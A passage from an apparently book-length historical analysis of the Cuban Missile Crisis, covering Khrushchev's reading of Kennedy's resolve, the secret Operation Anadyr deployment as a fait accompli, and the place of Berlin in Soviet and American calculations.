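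Berlin also gave Khrushchev evidence of Kennedy's firmness. At Vienna and afterwards, Kennedy repeatedly warned him against signing a treaty that would give East Germany control over Western access to the city. Khrushchev had staked his prestige on signing such a treaty by the end of 1961, yet in October he withdrew the deadline. That month, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Berlin Wall. Voorhees, in a book that History News Network reviewed, concludes that both leaders were determined to avoid escalation. If so, Khrushchev could have learned from Berlin that Kennedy was cautious, but he had little reason to think that Kennedy always gave in.

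### Reasons to fear Kennedy

In March 1962 Kennedy said that in some circumstances the United States might be the first to use nuclear weapons. In a speech in Sofia on 19 May, Khrushchev complained that Kennedy was threatening to be "the first to strike a blow". Two days later he put the missile plan to the Presidium. He raised Kennedy's remark again in June and July, and the CIA analysts wondered whether he was having second thoughts about the risks in Cuba. They believed McNamara's June speech about sparing cities had eased his worry a little, whereas Kahan and Long thought the speech made Soviet fears worse.

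Khrushchev had propaganda reasons to present the Americans as reckless, so these speeches are uncertain evidence of his private fears. Still, they are some evidence against the view that he expected Kennedy to put up with anything.

Khrushchev also had to consider whether Kennedy would prevail in Washington, because a timid president might be easy to bully but might also be unable to restrain his generals. In late August 1962, Soviet commentators noted that Kennedy had called an invasion of Cuba a mistake, but they warned that Americans who wanted to attack might change his mind. Khrushchev had had similar doubts about Eisenhower. According to the chapter *A Reputation for Resolute Action*, Khrushchev thought Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was directing the American side at the 1955 Geneva summit, so Eisenhower could not establish his own reputation there.

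The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), treat Khrushchev's secrecy as evidence against the familiar argument that he thought Kennedy lacked resolve. If he had thought so, he could have sent the missiles openly. In their view, he hid them because he expected Kennedy to stop an open deployment.

This is a good objection to the idea that Khrushchev thought Kennedy spineless, but it doesn't rule out a milder version. Khrushchev may have expected Kennedy to resist missiles on their way to Cuba but tolerate missiles already in place, much as he had tolerated the Berlin Wall.

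Khrushchev had no specific warning from Kennedy when he made his decision in May 1962, because Kennedy did not issue one until September, after the build-up had begun. Kennedy's earlier warnings were general. In April 1961 he had spoken of foreign intervention in the Western hemisphere, and that July he had said it would be a dangerous mistake to think the West too soft and divided to fight for its vital interests.

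### The CIA's account of his changing estimate

The CIA analysts believed that Khrushchev changed his mind about the American response while the missiles were on their way. Until late August, he was confident that Washington would accept them whenever it discovered them. After Kennedy's first warning, on 4 September, he thought there was a good chance that it would not. After the second, on 13 September, he thought the United States would probably resist, but he expected only a blockade followed by negotiations, which he could still turn to his advantage.

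Khrushchev's private conversations offer some support for this. A few days after the first warning, he reportedly told the American poet Robert Frost that modern liberals in the United States were "too liberal to fight", and he said something similar to another visitor on 11 September. But on 17 September he told a visitor that the Americans intended to blockade Cuba. He said that Soviet ships had orders to keep going even under fire, and that he would use submarines and rockets to protect their right of passage. He seems by then to have expected trouble, although he may also have been trying to frighten Washington out of a blockade.

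The analysts put more weight on a lie that Khrushchev meant for Kennedy. By their account, on 1 October he told a junior Soviet official stationed in Washington to assure Kennedy that Moscow would never send Cuba weapons "capable of reaching American targets". Earlier Soviet statements had been misleading, but this one was false, and the Americans would stop believing any of his assurances once they found the missiles. The analysts reasoned that he would accept that loss of trust only if he thought the Americans would resist when they discovered the missiles.

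The Presidium notes from May, which the analysts did not have, weaken this inference. They show that Khrushchev had planned from the start to install the missiles secretly and announce them later, so he might have lied in October simply to keep to his plan. The study also dated Castro's agreement to mid-April, about six weeks too early, and ranked protecting Cuba near the bottom of Khrushchev's aims, a ranking the same notes make doubtful.

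Kennedy's September warnings did not stop Khrushchev. All or nearly all of the medium-range missiles reached Cuba after 13 September. According to the study, he went ahead because he believed he could always take them out again. Handing East Germany control of access to Berlin would have been much harder to reverse, so he may have taken Kennedy's warnings about Berlin more seriously. If this is right, even an earlier warning about Cuba might not have stopped him.

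The analysts blamed the miscalculation mainly on wishful thinking. They argued that American conduct up to early 1962 suggested a slim chance of success, and that Khrushchev convinced himself success was probable. His colleagues did little to correct him. The study mentions a report that two marshals, Kirill Moskalenko and Filipp Golikov, opposed the plan and lost their posts. According to Arms Control Wonk's review of Plokhy's book, Anastas Mikoyan was the only one of his fellow leaders to urge serious caution.

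### Whether past retreats invite challenges

The familiar argument applies a general theory that a government that backs down will face more challenges later. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped American thinking about deterrence, held that the 30,000 American deaths in Korea were "undoubtedly worth it" for their effect on Soviet expectations (cited in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016, *What American Credibility Myth?*).

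Jonathan Mercer argues in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that an enemy who retreats seldom gets a reputation for weakness. People tend to attribute behavior they dislike to a person's character and behavior they welcome to the person's circumstances, and they welcome an enemy's retreat. If Mercer is right, Khrushchev should have attributed Kennedy's conduct in the Bay of Pigs to his difficult situation. But the remarks that Khrushchev's son and Shevchenko remembered are about Kennedy's character. If they are accurate, they are evidence against Mercer's theory, at least in this case.

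In *What causes credibility?* (2001), Daryl Press used American and British archives to study how leaders judged Soviet threats during three crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down. If credibility depended on past conduct, Western leaders should have stopped believing the threats, but they took them more seriously over time. Press concludes that they judged a threat by whether the Soviet Union had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. He also found that German leaders in the 1930s believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany, whatever the Allies had done before.

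Press's finding raises a problem for Kennedy's argument about credibility. American officials worried constantly about their own reputation, assuming Khrushchev would judge them by it, although they did not judge him by his.

Press's records concern how Western leaders judged Khrushchev, so they can't show whether Khrushchev judged Kennedy by his past conduct. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo add two general objections. First, past conduct helps people decide how resolved an opponent is, so it may influence leaders who never mention it. Second, reputation should matter most before a crisis, when a government deciding whether to issue a challenge has little else to go on. Once a crisis begins, troop movements and diplomacy provide fresher information. Across a broad range of historical disputes, they found that countries that gave in were twice as likely to face another challenge as countries that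 stood firm or fought. But countries that give in may also be weaker or care less in ways that are hard to measure, which would also invite challenges.

*Fighting for Credibility* objects that sceptics tend to avoid the question of how adversaries learn what they need to know. The objection applies well to Khrushchev. Even if he cared only about American power and interests, he had to judge how much Cuba mattered to Kennedy, and Kennedy's conduct at the Bay of Pigs was an obvious source of evidence.

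How much he should have learned from it depends on what a firm president would have done. Suppose he began by thinking Kennedy equally likely to be firm or timid, and that a timid president would abandon the exiles nine times in ten. If a firm president would do so six times in ten, because the plan was poor and the prize not worth a war, the chance that Kennedy was timid becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

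Suppose Khrushchev initially saw a 50 per cent chance that Kennedy was irresolute, and believed an irresolute president would abandon the Bay of Pigs invaders nine times in ten. If he thought a firm president would abandon them six times in ten, the retreat would raise his estimate only to 60 per cent. If he thought a firm president would do so only twice in ten, it would rise to 82 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree that reputations exist and still disagree about what the Bay of Pigs revealed.

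Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) argues that individual leaders, as well as states, have reputations, which form early and are hard to change. Lupton thinks Kennedy gained a reputation for irresolution with Khrushchev because he talked tough in his campaign but failed to follow through at the Bay of Pigs, and that this reputation lasted until the missile crisis.

Two political scientists question this in *Roundtable Review 14-12* (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023). Brian Blankenship points out that nobody can know what Khrushchev would have thought if Kennedy had not talked tough first. Kathleen Powers suggests that Khrushchev may have noticed whatever confirmed his first impression and filtered out later signs of firmness. Her suggestion fits the CIA's charge of wishful thinking and would mean that Kennedy had only limited control over his reputation.

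### What Khrushchev got wrong

If Khrushchev thought Kennedy disliked using force, he was largely right. Kennedy chose a quarantine over an air strike, which gave Khrushchev time to withdraw the missiles and keep Cuba as an ally. The CIA study credits Khrushchev with foreseeing this, though it is otherwise scathing about his judgement.

Khrushchev was more seriously wrong about how much Kennedy thought was at stake. According to Press's theory, he should have expected resistance because American forces were overwhelmingly strong around Cuba, unless he believed that Kennedy did not care enough to use them. He seems to have believed roughly that, since he had put up with the Jupiter missiles himself. The idea was not absurd, given McNamara's own view of the missiles in Cuba, but the analysts point out that if Khrushchev hoped to gain so much from them, he should have expected Kennedy to see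 how much he stood to lose.

His other serious error was to expect to finish the missile sites before the Americans discovered them. A U-2 photographed the sites while his troops were still building them. Kennedy had accepted the Berlin Wall once it existed, and he might have been readier to accept missiles that were already operational.

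## The plan to reveal the missiles only when they were ready

Khrushchev planned for Kennedy to learn of the missiles in November 1962, once they were ready to fire. He was attempting a fait accompli, in which one side makes a change on its own and finishes it before the other can respond. The other side must then accept the change or undo it by force.

The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) recounts how the political scientist Dan Altman explains a fait accompli, using the example of a robber who wants a wallet. The robber can kill the owner and take it (brute force), threaten to shoot unless the owner hands it over (coercion), or snatch it and count on the owner not to press the matter (a fait accompli). Khrushchev had used threats and deadlines over Berlin, but in Cuba he demanded nothing. If he had deployed the missiles openly, he would have announced them before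 shipping them, and Kennedy could have objected while they were still in Soviet ports.

The timing determined who would have to take the next dangerous step. If Kennedy had known about the missiles while they were still at sea, he could have put warships in their way, and Khrushchev would have had to turn back or order his captains to force a passage. Once the missiles were ready in Cuba, Khrushchev would only have had to leave them there, and Kennedy would have had to bomb, invade or threaten. Kennedy's task would also have been harder because his September warnings were attempts at deterrence, which succeeds if the opponent does nothing. Getting finished missiles removed would have required compellence, which means using threats or pressure to make an opponent stop or undo something it is already doing, and Khrushchev could not have given in without visibly retreating.

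A fait accompli is still a gamble on how much the other side will tolerate. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 expecting Britain to accept the loss, but Britain went to war and retook them.

### Operation Anadyr

According to HistoryNet, before Khrushchev committed to the plan, his colleague Anastas Mikoyan warned him that the Americans would easily find the launchers and bomb them, probably killing Soviet soldiers. Mikoyan asked what Moscow would do then, and Khrushchev eventually replied that they would ask Castro and then decide.

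Malinovsky and Zakharov submitted the plan on 24 May 1962 in a single copy, written without a draft. They gave the operation the code name Anadyr, after a river in the far north-east of Russia, and some of the troops received winter clothing to strengthen the impression of an Arctic exercise. Three regiments would take MRBMs to Cuba and two would take IRBMs, with eight launchers in each regiment and 60 missiles in all. Two antiaircraft divisions would sail in July and August. Moving the whole force would take 70 to 80 ships. Malinovsky and Zakharov expected the troops to have the MRBM positions ready within ten days of reaching them, but allowed about four months for the IRBM sites.

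At the end of May, Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, went to Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert and put the proposal to Castro, who agreed. Radchenko and Zubok report that Biryuzov, an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, came home and told Khrushchev that the island's palm trees would hide them.

The *Report of Major-General Igor Demyanovich Statsenko, Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962) describes the deception behind the plan, which his division had to carry out. His scouts posed as agricultural specialists and geological surveyors. Crews unloaded the missiles at night in blacked-out ports while divers checked the hulls and the harbour floor every two hours. Convoys moved between midnight and five in the morning, after decoy trucks had set off down other roads. Cuban police closed the real routes by staging car accidents and evacuating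 the supposed victims. The Soviet soldiers wore Cuban uniforms, and their officers forbade them to speak Russian. At first only three Cubans, including the Castro brothers, knew the purpose of these measures, and the number never rose above 15.

Moscow also kept the missiles secret from its East European allies. In *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, Kramer (1995) finds no evidence that the Soviet Union told them about the missiles before Kennedy did.

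The first six missiles reached the port of Casilda on 9 September, according to Statsenko. Since the crossing took about two weeks, they must already have been at sea when Kennedy issued his first warning on 4 September. The 8 September start date for the shipments in the chronology is therefore too late. The other 36 missiles, including a few for training, arrived between 16 September and 16 October, after Kennedy's second warning.

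Soviet assurances to Washington in these weeks relied on an ambiguity in the word "defensive", which could describe a weapon's capability or its purpose. Kennedy's first warning had distinguished between offensive and defensive capabilities. Two days later the Soviet ambassador called his country's actions in Cuba defensive, and on 11 September the Soviet government said that the weapons had a defensive purpose. The CIA analysts thought this wording might persuade Kennedy that there were no missiles or, if he found them anyway, encourage him to accept them as protection for Cuba.

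Khrushchev planned to reveal the missiles himself in November, after the American congressional elections on the 6th. He would visit the United Nations in New York, and he and Castro would publish a defence treaty. Waiting until after the vote would spare Kennedy the pressure of an election campaign and give the missiles time to become operational.

By Statsenko's schedule, however, only part of the force would have been ready. The three MRBM regiments were due by 1 November, but the four IRBM battalions were due on 7 November, 1 December (two of them) and 1 January. In the middle of November, then, Khrushchev could have announced 28 working launchers out of 40, and fewer if construction fell further behind. (The CIA analysts supposed that he had planned for everything to be operational by about that time.)

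### How the Americans found the sites

Statsenko flew over Cuba in July 1962 and saw that the palm trees would not hide the missiles. According to Radchenko and Zubok, the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground. Statsenko and his officers told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev, who went on believing that the operation would stay secret until the missiles were in place.

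The CIA analysts believed that Khrushchev knew he could not hide the big IRBM sites from aerial photography, so he tried to deceive the Americans without counting on success. This would require his experts to have told him the truth. Radchenko and Zubok had Soviet military records, unavailable to the analysts, which suggest that the experts did not tell him the truth, although Mikoyan had warned him in May of much the same risk of discovery.

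The launch sites caused other problems. The scouts had to inspect 151 areas on foot, about 900 square kilometres in all, to choose ten. The Cuban government allowed no more than 450 hectares for each area, so the equipment was crowded together. The soil was too wet for dugouts, so the troops lived in tent cities, which Statsenko called one of the main signs that gave away their location. His superiors had also rejected three areas he considered the most suitable. The Wilson Center reports, from the documents Russia declassified in 2022, that the climate corroded equipment and blew fuses.

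Even so, the secret lasted more than a month after the first missiles landed, largely because no American U-2 flew over the interior of western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. Photographs taken at the end of August had revealed Soviet antiaircraft missiles there, and on 9 September a U-2 flown by a Taiwanese pilot was lost over China. Officials in Washington, worried about another incident, kept most flights to the edges of the island, and cloud delayed several of them.

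The Soviets needed about seven and a half weeks after the first missiles arrived to complete the MRBM regiments on 1 November, but the gap in American coverage gave them only five. If U-2s had flown over western Cuba regularly in September, Kennedy would probably have learned of the sites while most of the missiles were still on their way. If the gap had lasted another two and a half weeks, all 24 MRBM launchers might have been ready before he knew about any of them.

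Soviet air defences did not stop American reconnaissance flights over Cuba in time to keep the missiles secret. An American evaluation released by the State Department dates the first signs of a working air-defence network to 12 October, only two days before a U-2 photographed the missile sites.

The warheads began to arrive on 4 October, and American intelligence never detected them while they were in Cuba, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). They were small and stored under guard, which made them much easier to hide than launch sites with tents, roads and vehicles.

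### The danger of half-finished sites

A fait accompli is most dangerous if the other side discovers it before it is complete. Before the missiles arrived, Kennedy had nothing to bomb. If all of them had been ready, he would have had little hope of bombing them without the Soviets firing some. While the missiles were still being prepared, he had a reason to attack that weakened every day, and the Soviets had a reason to work faster.

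The number of launchers ready on a given day depends on how "ready" is defined. The State Department's *Supplement 2 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, written on 21 October, distinguishes between emergency and full capability. A site with emergency capability could launch some missiles if ordered, while one with full capability could fire its whole first load within six to eight hours. An earlier evaluation, also released by the State Department, found that at least 16 missiles could be fired within 18 hours of a decision to launch.

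Statsenko recorded that his first regiment reached full combat readiness on 20 October. By the morning of 23 October he considered a second regiment and half of a third "in essence ready", though some engineering work was unfinished. With eight launchers per regiment, that makes 20, the number Garthoff counted as fully operational on 27 October. This is hard to reconcile with Norris, who attributes to Statsenko a figure of six to eight operational launchers on 28 October. Statsenko may have been using a stricter standard for that figure, but it probably understates what his troops could have fired in an emergency.

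If an air strike had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, as in the earlier calculation, the chance that it would leave no ready launcher standing was

- 0.9⁸ ≈ 43 per cent on 20 October, with eight ready;
- 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent on 23 October, with 20 ready.

Neither figure was good enough for a president worried about losing a city, but three days of waiting had made the odds much worse.

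Statsenko, on the Soviet side, faced the same deadline. His unfinished launchers could provoke an attack, but he could not yet use them to respond to one. He had crews working around the clock, and on the night of 24 October he took fuelling equipment and men from two regiments to complete the third. He saw these as sensible precautions in case of war, but American analysts could interpret faster work on the sites as preparation to fire.

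The Americans also could not know what orders Soviet officers had. Radchenko and Zubok write, in a passage reprinted by Current (2023), that the troops needed an order from Moscow to launch nuclear missiles at the United States, but Kennedy could not rely on that when considering an air strike.

For the plan to work, the sites had to be finished and Kennedy had to learn of the missiles from Khrushchev, with no time to prepare. Instead, a U-2 discovered them, which gave Kennedy six days to choose a response in private and the chance to announce their presence before Khrushchev did. By the time the launchers were ready, Kennedy had publicly demanded their removal. Statsenko's third regiment was fully equipped by the end of 25 October, but Khrushchev still withdrew the missiles three days later.

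### If Khrushchev had announced the missiles

Castro wanted to publish the agreement. He thought two sovereign states had every right to make it, and that hiding it would suggest otherwise. In late August 1962 he sent Ernesto "Che" Guevara and another Cuban official, Emilio Aragonés, to persuade Khrushchev. Khrushchev refused. He told them he would send the Baltic Fleet if the Americans made trouble, and he never signed the agreement.

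If Khrushchev and Castro had announced a treaty in June 1962, it would have looked very much like the American arrangement with Turkey, which the Soviet Union had tolerated. Kennedy might have found it hard to object.

Kennedy would have had a much weaker case against an openly announced deployment. He had not yet promised to act against offensive missiles in Cuba, so accepting them would not have meant breaking his word. The United States would have had no Soviet lies to expose at the United Nations. The European allies, long used to living within range of Soviet missiles, would have had less sympathy for him, and Latin American governments might not have voted unanimously against a published treaty. Kennedy might have said that the missiles made no difference, as he later wished he had.

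But Kennedy would have been in a much better position to stop an open deployment in June, when there were no Soviet missiles in Cuba and no regiments to protect them. He could have declared that he would not allow such weapons to land, and the US Navy controlled the sea around the island. Khrushchev would then have had to decide whether to send ships against a blockade. Public opinion and the Joint Chiefs would have pressed Kennedy to act whether or not the deployment was legal. The Soviet Union had tolerated the Jupiters, but that did not oblige him to tolerate missiles in Cuba. This possibility is the basis for Lebow and Stein's argument that Khrushchev chose secrecy because he expected Kennedy to stop an open deployment.

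The second answer is more convincing as a prediction, since governments have often resisted things they had no good legal case against. Kennedy would probably still have tried to keep the missiles out, but over a longer period and with less danger, because no launcher would have been days from completion. The two sides might have agreed on a treaty that allowed Soviet troops in Cuba but no long-range missiles. Khrushchev could have accepted that if he mainly wanted to protect Castro. But if he also wanted to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, he needed the missiles in Cuba, and secrecy may have looked like the only way to get them there.

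### How often states gain by fait accompli

Altman's data suggest that Khrushchev had chosen a method that often works. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), Altman collected every case he could find between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory in the hope of avoiding war. He compared these land grabs with cases in which a state gave up territory because of a publicly declared threat. He found 112 land grabs and 13 cessions under threat. The ratio has been even higher since 1945, at 82 to two.

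The National Interest points out that the first total is slightly misleading because it includes 28 cases in which the victim immediately tried to take the land back, each of which Altman counted as another land grab. Without them, there were 84 seizures, still more than six times the number of successful threats. Victims immediately tried to reverse a third of those 84. The data exclude conquests by brute force, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

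These figures show how states have gained territory, but not how often either method succeeds, since comparing success rates would also require the number of failed threats. Altman's count would also miss any concession a state made because of a threat that nobody made publicly.

Altman (2015) found in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that two-thirds of land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. Khrushchev tried to create a grey area in Kennedy's warnings by saying the weapons had a defensive purpose. This had little chance of working, because Kennedy had defined the forbidden weapons by what they could do.

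Kennedy's warnings did not stop the deployment. This fits Altman's later remark, in slides published by NSI (2018), that a clear declared policy is "no panacea" against faits accomplis. Altman often prefers tripwires, small forces that an opponent would have to attack to advance. The United States had no obvious way to place one between Soviet ships and a willing Cuban government, but the Soviet troops in Cuba were a tripwire against an American invasion.

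The comparison with seizing land is uncertain because the missiles in Cuba differed in several ways. A few hundred soldiers can occupy an island in a day, but Statsenko's division needed months, and a single photograph could expose it in that time. Khrushchev took nothing that belonged to the United States, and Castro had invited him, which might have made the change easier to accept. But land grabs usually succeed by staying small, and these missiles could destroy Washington. Withdrawing them was also easier than giving back territory.

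## Berlin in American and Soviet calculations

Khrushchev meant to reveal the missiles in November 1962, and he had promised to return to the dispute over Berlin in the same month. Some American officials suspected that the two plans were one. Accounts of the crisis often run together three separate claims:

- Khrushchev sent the missiles to help him force the Western powers out of West Berlin (the Berlin hypothesis).
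- Kennedy and his advisers believed that this was his purpose.
- Kennedy and his advisers feared that he would seize West Berlin in reply to American action in Cuba.

The Americans could have feared a reprisal in Berlin whatever they thought Khrushchev's original purpose was, and they could have been wrong about both.

### Why West Berlin depended on the nuclear threat

West Berlin was the part of the city that American, British and French troops had occupied since 1945. It lay inside communist East Germany, about 170 kilometres by road from West Germany. Stalin cut the roads and railways in 1948, and Western aircraft supplied West Berlin for nearly a year until he reopened them.

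The Western powers based their right to be in Berlin on the wartime occupation of Germany. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev replied that occupation rights could last only as long as the state of war, and that a peace treaty would end them. He threatened to sign such a treaty with East Germany, which would then claim control of the routes into the city.

East Germany could also have restricted access to Berlin gradually. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001), a volume of Kennedy's taped conversations, includes a 17 October meeting at which the West German foreign minister, Gerhard Schroeder, explained how. East German guards already stamped travellers' identity cards. If they began calling the stamp a visa, they could refuse to issue it. Once the West had accepted visas for civilians, it would struggle to explain why soldiers should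 not need similar papers. Kennedy wondered whether world opinion would accept fighting up the motorway to Berlin over a visa.

The Western garrisons could not have held the city against the Soviet army. Kennedy thought the Soviets could take it in two hours, according to the transcript in Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. At the same meeting Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, said that Khrushchev had every local advantage and needed to worry only about nuclear war. The garrisons therefore served as a tripwire, because an attack would kill American soldiers and the United States threatened to retaliate. McNamara said publicly on 28 September that the country would use "whatever weapons are needed" to protect its vital interests, including access to Berlin.

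This threat was hard to make believable because carrying it out might have destroyed the United States. Khrushchev had been telling visitors that Americans would not fight, and Kennedy had heard that French president Charles de Gaulle was saying the same.

### Whether Khrushchev sent the missiles to win Berlin

Khrushchev gave the Americans several reasons to expect trouble in November. In a letter of 28 September, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) discussed nuclear testing, West Berlin and Cuba. He called West Berlin a "dangerous hotbed" and proposed resuming talks in the second half of November. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes his assurance that he would do nothing about the city in the meantime. On 16 October he again told the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, that he would make no move before the congressional elections. Two days later Gromyko told Kennedy that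 without an agreement his government would be "compelled" to end the Western presence, which he compared to a rotten tooth.

The timing would make sense if Khrushchev wanted working missiles in Cuba before he confronted the West over Berlin. They could plausibly have helped him there, because the defence of Berlin depended on American willingness to use nuclear weapons first, and missiles in Cuba would have made first use more dangerous for the United States. Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow, in the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, find Berlin a more satisfying explanation for the deployment than the defence of Cuba.

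But Khrushchev had been threatening to sign a German peace treaty since 1958, so he might well have raised Berlin again in November 1962 even if he had never sent missiles to Cuba. He also had reason to wait until after the elections regardless of the missiles, because Kennedy could hardly make concessions during a campaign. In the September letter, Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would have said nothing about West Berlin if Kennedy had not issued a statement on Cuba. If true, this suggests he was using Berlin to warn the Americans away from Cuba.

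On 29 September, before he knew about the missiles, Kennedy asked why Khrushchev would build up Cuba militarily when doing so made it much harder for an American president to accept a deal over Berlin. Bohlen answered that this was probably "a complete blank page" in Khrushchev's mind, since Soviet leaders did not understand how public opinion limited a president. Bohlen may have been right, but if so, Khrushchev was poorly prepared to plan a combined campaign over Cuba and Berlin.

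The Soviet records released so far contain little support for the Berlin hypothesis. Berlin does not appear in the notes on Khrushchev's proposal in May, and Radchenko and Zubok emphasise other motives. Khrushchev probably did expect the missiles to strengthen his hand in the November talks. Saying that he sent them for that purpose is a much stronger claim, and nobody has produced a Soviet plan for using the missiles in Cuba to obtain a settlement in Berlin.

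### What Kennedy and his advisers believed

On 17 October Llewellyn Thompson, who had recently returned from his post as ambassador in Moscow, told his colleagues that Khrushchev wanted a showdown over Berlin and thought the missiles had prepared him for it. Taylor and McCone agreed. George Ball, the under secretary of state, doubted that the Soviet leaders understood what they had done. Schroeder, who knew nothing of the missiles, told Kennedy that morning that he was not sure Moscow intended to intensify the Berlin crisis. He pointed out that few other governments supported a separate peace treaty, and that the Soviets had almost run out of steps they could take in Berlin without a confrontation.

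Thompson refined his view the next day. He now thought the point of the deployment was to bring about negotiations with Kennedy, and said Khrushchev's promise to leave Berlin alone until after the elections seemed "all related to this".

Kennedy came close to the Berlin hypothesis without quite adopting it. He told the Joint Chiefs on 19 October that Berlin mattered most to the Soviets and that Khrushchev had personally committed himself to it. But he mainly argued that the missiles put Khrushchev in a good position whatever the Americans did, which could be true even if Khrushchev had not planned it. In September Kennedy had also considered something like the reverse. He seems to have thought that the Soviets were holding back in Berlin because the United States could retaliate against Cuba, and that they were arming Cuba to make such retaliation harder.

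### The fear of a reprisal

The fear that Khrushchev would seize Berlin predated the missile crisis. On 29 September Kennedy said he had always supposed that the Soviets would "just grab West Berlin" if the United States invaded Cuba. Thompson thought they were more likely to move against Iran, because taking Berlin would mean fighting American troops. On 5 October Kennedy told Willy Brandt, the mayor of West Berlin, that without Berlin the United States would feel free to act against Cuba.

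The discussion on 18 October, which Naftali and Zelikow also transcribe, turned repeatedly to the same danger. McNamara expected an air strike to kill at least several hundred Soviet citizens and thought Khrushchev would have to respond strongly. Dillon said, "I think they'll take Berlin." McNamara then asked what taking Berlin would actually involve, and the group worked through it:

1. Soviet troops would enter the city.
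2. The American garrison would fight, and the Soviets would overrun it.
3. The United States would have to go to general war.

When Kennedy asked whether that meant a nuclear exchange, Taylor replied, "Guess you have to." (Taylor thought Khrushchev would be more likely to use East German forces, and Thompson expected him to create a crisis over the city before he attacked it.)

Kennedy repeatedly questioned the seemingly decisive argument against bombing Cuba, that Khrushchev would retaliate by seizing Berlin. "He's going to take Berlin anyway," Kennedy said. If so, sparing the missiles would not save the city, and what mattered was how much an attack on Cuba would add to the existing danger.

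If Khrushchev took Berlin after an American strike on Cuba, the Europeans would blame Washington for losing the city over missiles that, as Kennedy said, did not bother them. If he took it after the Americans had done nothing, Kennedy would have more European sympathy but face more Soviet missiles.

Some of Kennedy's advisers thought that using force in Cuba would protect Berlin. Thompson, who preferred a blockade, said the strongest argument for a strike was that it would make a move on Berlin look dangerous to Khrushchev. Taylor agreed that a strike would make the American promise to defend the city more believable.

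Kennedy met his advisers again that night, without a tape recorder, and dictated a summary around midnight. Bundy had argued against any action because he thought it would inevitably bring a Soviet reprisal in Berlin, which would divide the alliance. He preferred to take note of the missiles and wait for the confrontation over Berlin. Everyone else, Kennedy said, thought that inaction would make the allies doubt American promises about Berlin, and that the confrontation would come within two or three months anyway, when the Soviets would have a large missile force in Cuba. The group favoured a blockade.

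### The argument with the Joint Chiefs

The next morning Kennedy explained the problem to the Joint Chiefs, who wanted a surprise attack. In the recording that Naftali and Zelikow transcribe, he goes through the main choices and how he expected the Soviets to respond to each.

| American choice | What Kennedy expected over Berlin | The difficulty for him |
|---|---|---|
| Air strike | The Soviets take the city by force | He could answer only with nuclear weapons, and the allies would blame him |
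| Blockade of Cuba | The Soviets blockade Berlin | Europeans would say the Americans had started it |
| No action | The Soviets squeeze Berlin once the missiles are ready | He would face the same dispute in a weaker position |

"I don't think we've got any satisfactory alternatives," Kennedy concluded. He worried that an American attack on Cuba might give Khrushchev cover to take Berlin, as the Suez crisis had given the Soviet Union cover to crush the Hungarian uprising in 1956.

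LeMay, now the Air Force chief, disagreed. He expected no reprisal as long as Kennedy made clear that the United States would fight for Berlin, and he thought that leaving the missiles alone would encourage Khrushchev to push harder there. He cited Lebanon, where American marines had landed in 1958 and the Soviets had done nothing. But nobody had opposed that landing, and the planned attack on Cuba would kill Soviet soldiers. Kennedy replied that the Soviets could no more ignore such an attack than he could ignore the missiles. He recalled that Moscow had expelled two Americans after the United States expelled two Soviet officials from the United Nations as spies.

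General Earle Wheeler, the Army chief, suggested a way to avoid nuclear war if the Soviets surrounded Berlin without storming it. He said the city could hold out for a long time while the West put economic and diplomatic pressure on the whole Soviet bloc. His suggestion did not address a sudden seizure of the city, which was what Kennedy feared most.

The fear of losing Berlin therefore counted against both an air strike and doing nothing. A blockade of Cuba risked a Soviet blockade of Berlin in return, but this was the easiest of the three dangers to manage. A Berlin blockade would leave time to negotiate, and Alexis Johnson had already predicted that Khrushchev would try to trade one blockade for the other. Kennedy had other reasons to prefer blockading Cuba, including the chance that it would kill nobody. He still took the danger to Berlin seriously enough to hold a separate meeting on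 crisis planning for the city on 22 October, the day of his speech. The Miller Center's *Meeting of Berlin Group on Crisis Planning* lists this meeting among his secret recordings.

### What Khrushchev did about Berlin

Khrushchev neither blockaded nor seized West Berlin during the crisis, although his own diplomats had suggested putting pressure on the city. On 23 October Dobrynin proposed in a cable from Washington that Moscow hint at measures there, starting with the land routes and leaving the air routes open to avoid a rapid confrontation. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, also recommended pressure. Khrushchev's foreign-policy aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled in *The Caribbean Crisis* (1992) that Khrushchev reacted angrily and said he could do without such advice, as he did not want to add fuel to the conflict.

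Troyanovsky was writing thirty years later, but his account fits both what Khrushchev did and Thompson's remark on 18 October that Khrushchev had shown for four years that he was reluctant to gamble on Berlin. Kennedy and several of his advisers seem to have overestimated how readily Khrushchev would use the city against them.

Their fear was still reasonable. Experienced Soviet officials thought of the same countermove, and although Khrushchev did not make it in response to a quarantine that had killed no Soviet soldiers, he might have answered an air strike very differently. LeMay could also have claimed that American warnings about Berlin had worked, since Khrushchev would have behaved the same way whether he was afraid to move against the city or had never wanted to.

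Khrushchev's restraint over Berlin is a little more informative about why he sent the missiles. If he had wanted them mainly for a confrontation over Berlin, one might expect him to have asked for something there when he began to bargain. Instead he asked for a promise not to invade Cuba, and then for the removal of the Jupiters. He never signed the peace treaty with East Germany. In January 1963 he told East Germany's ruling party that a treaty had become less urgent since the Wall was built.

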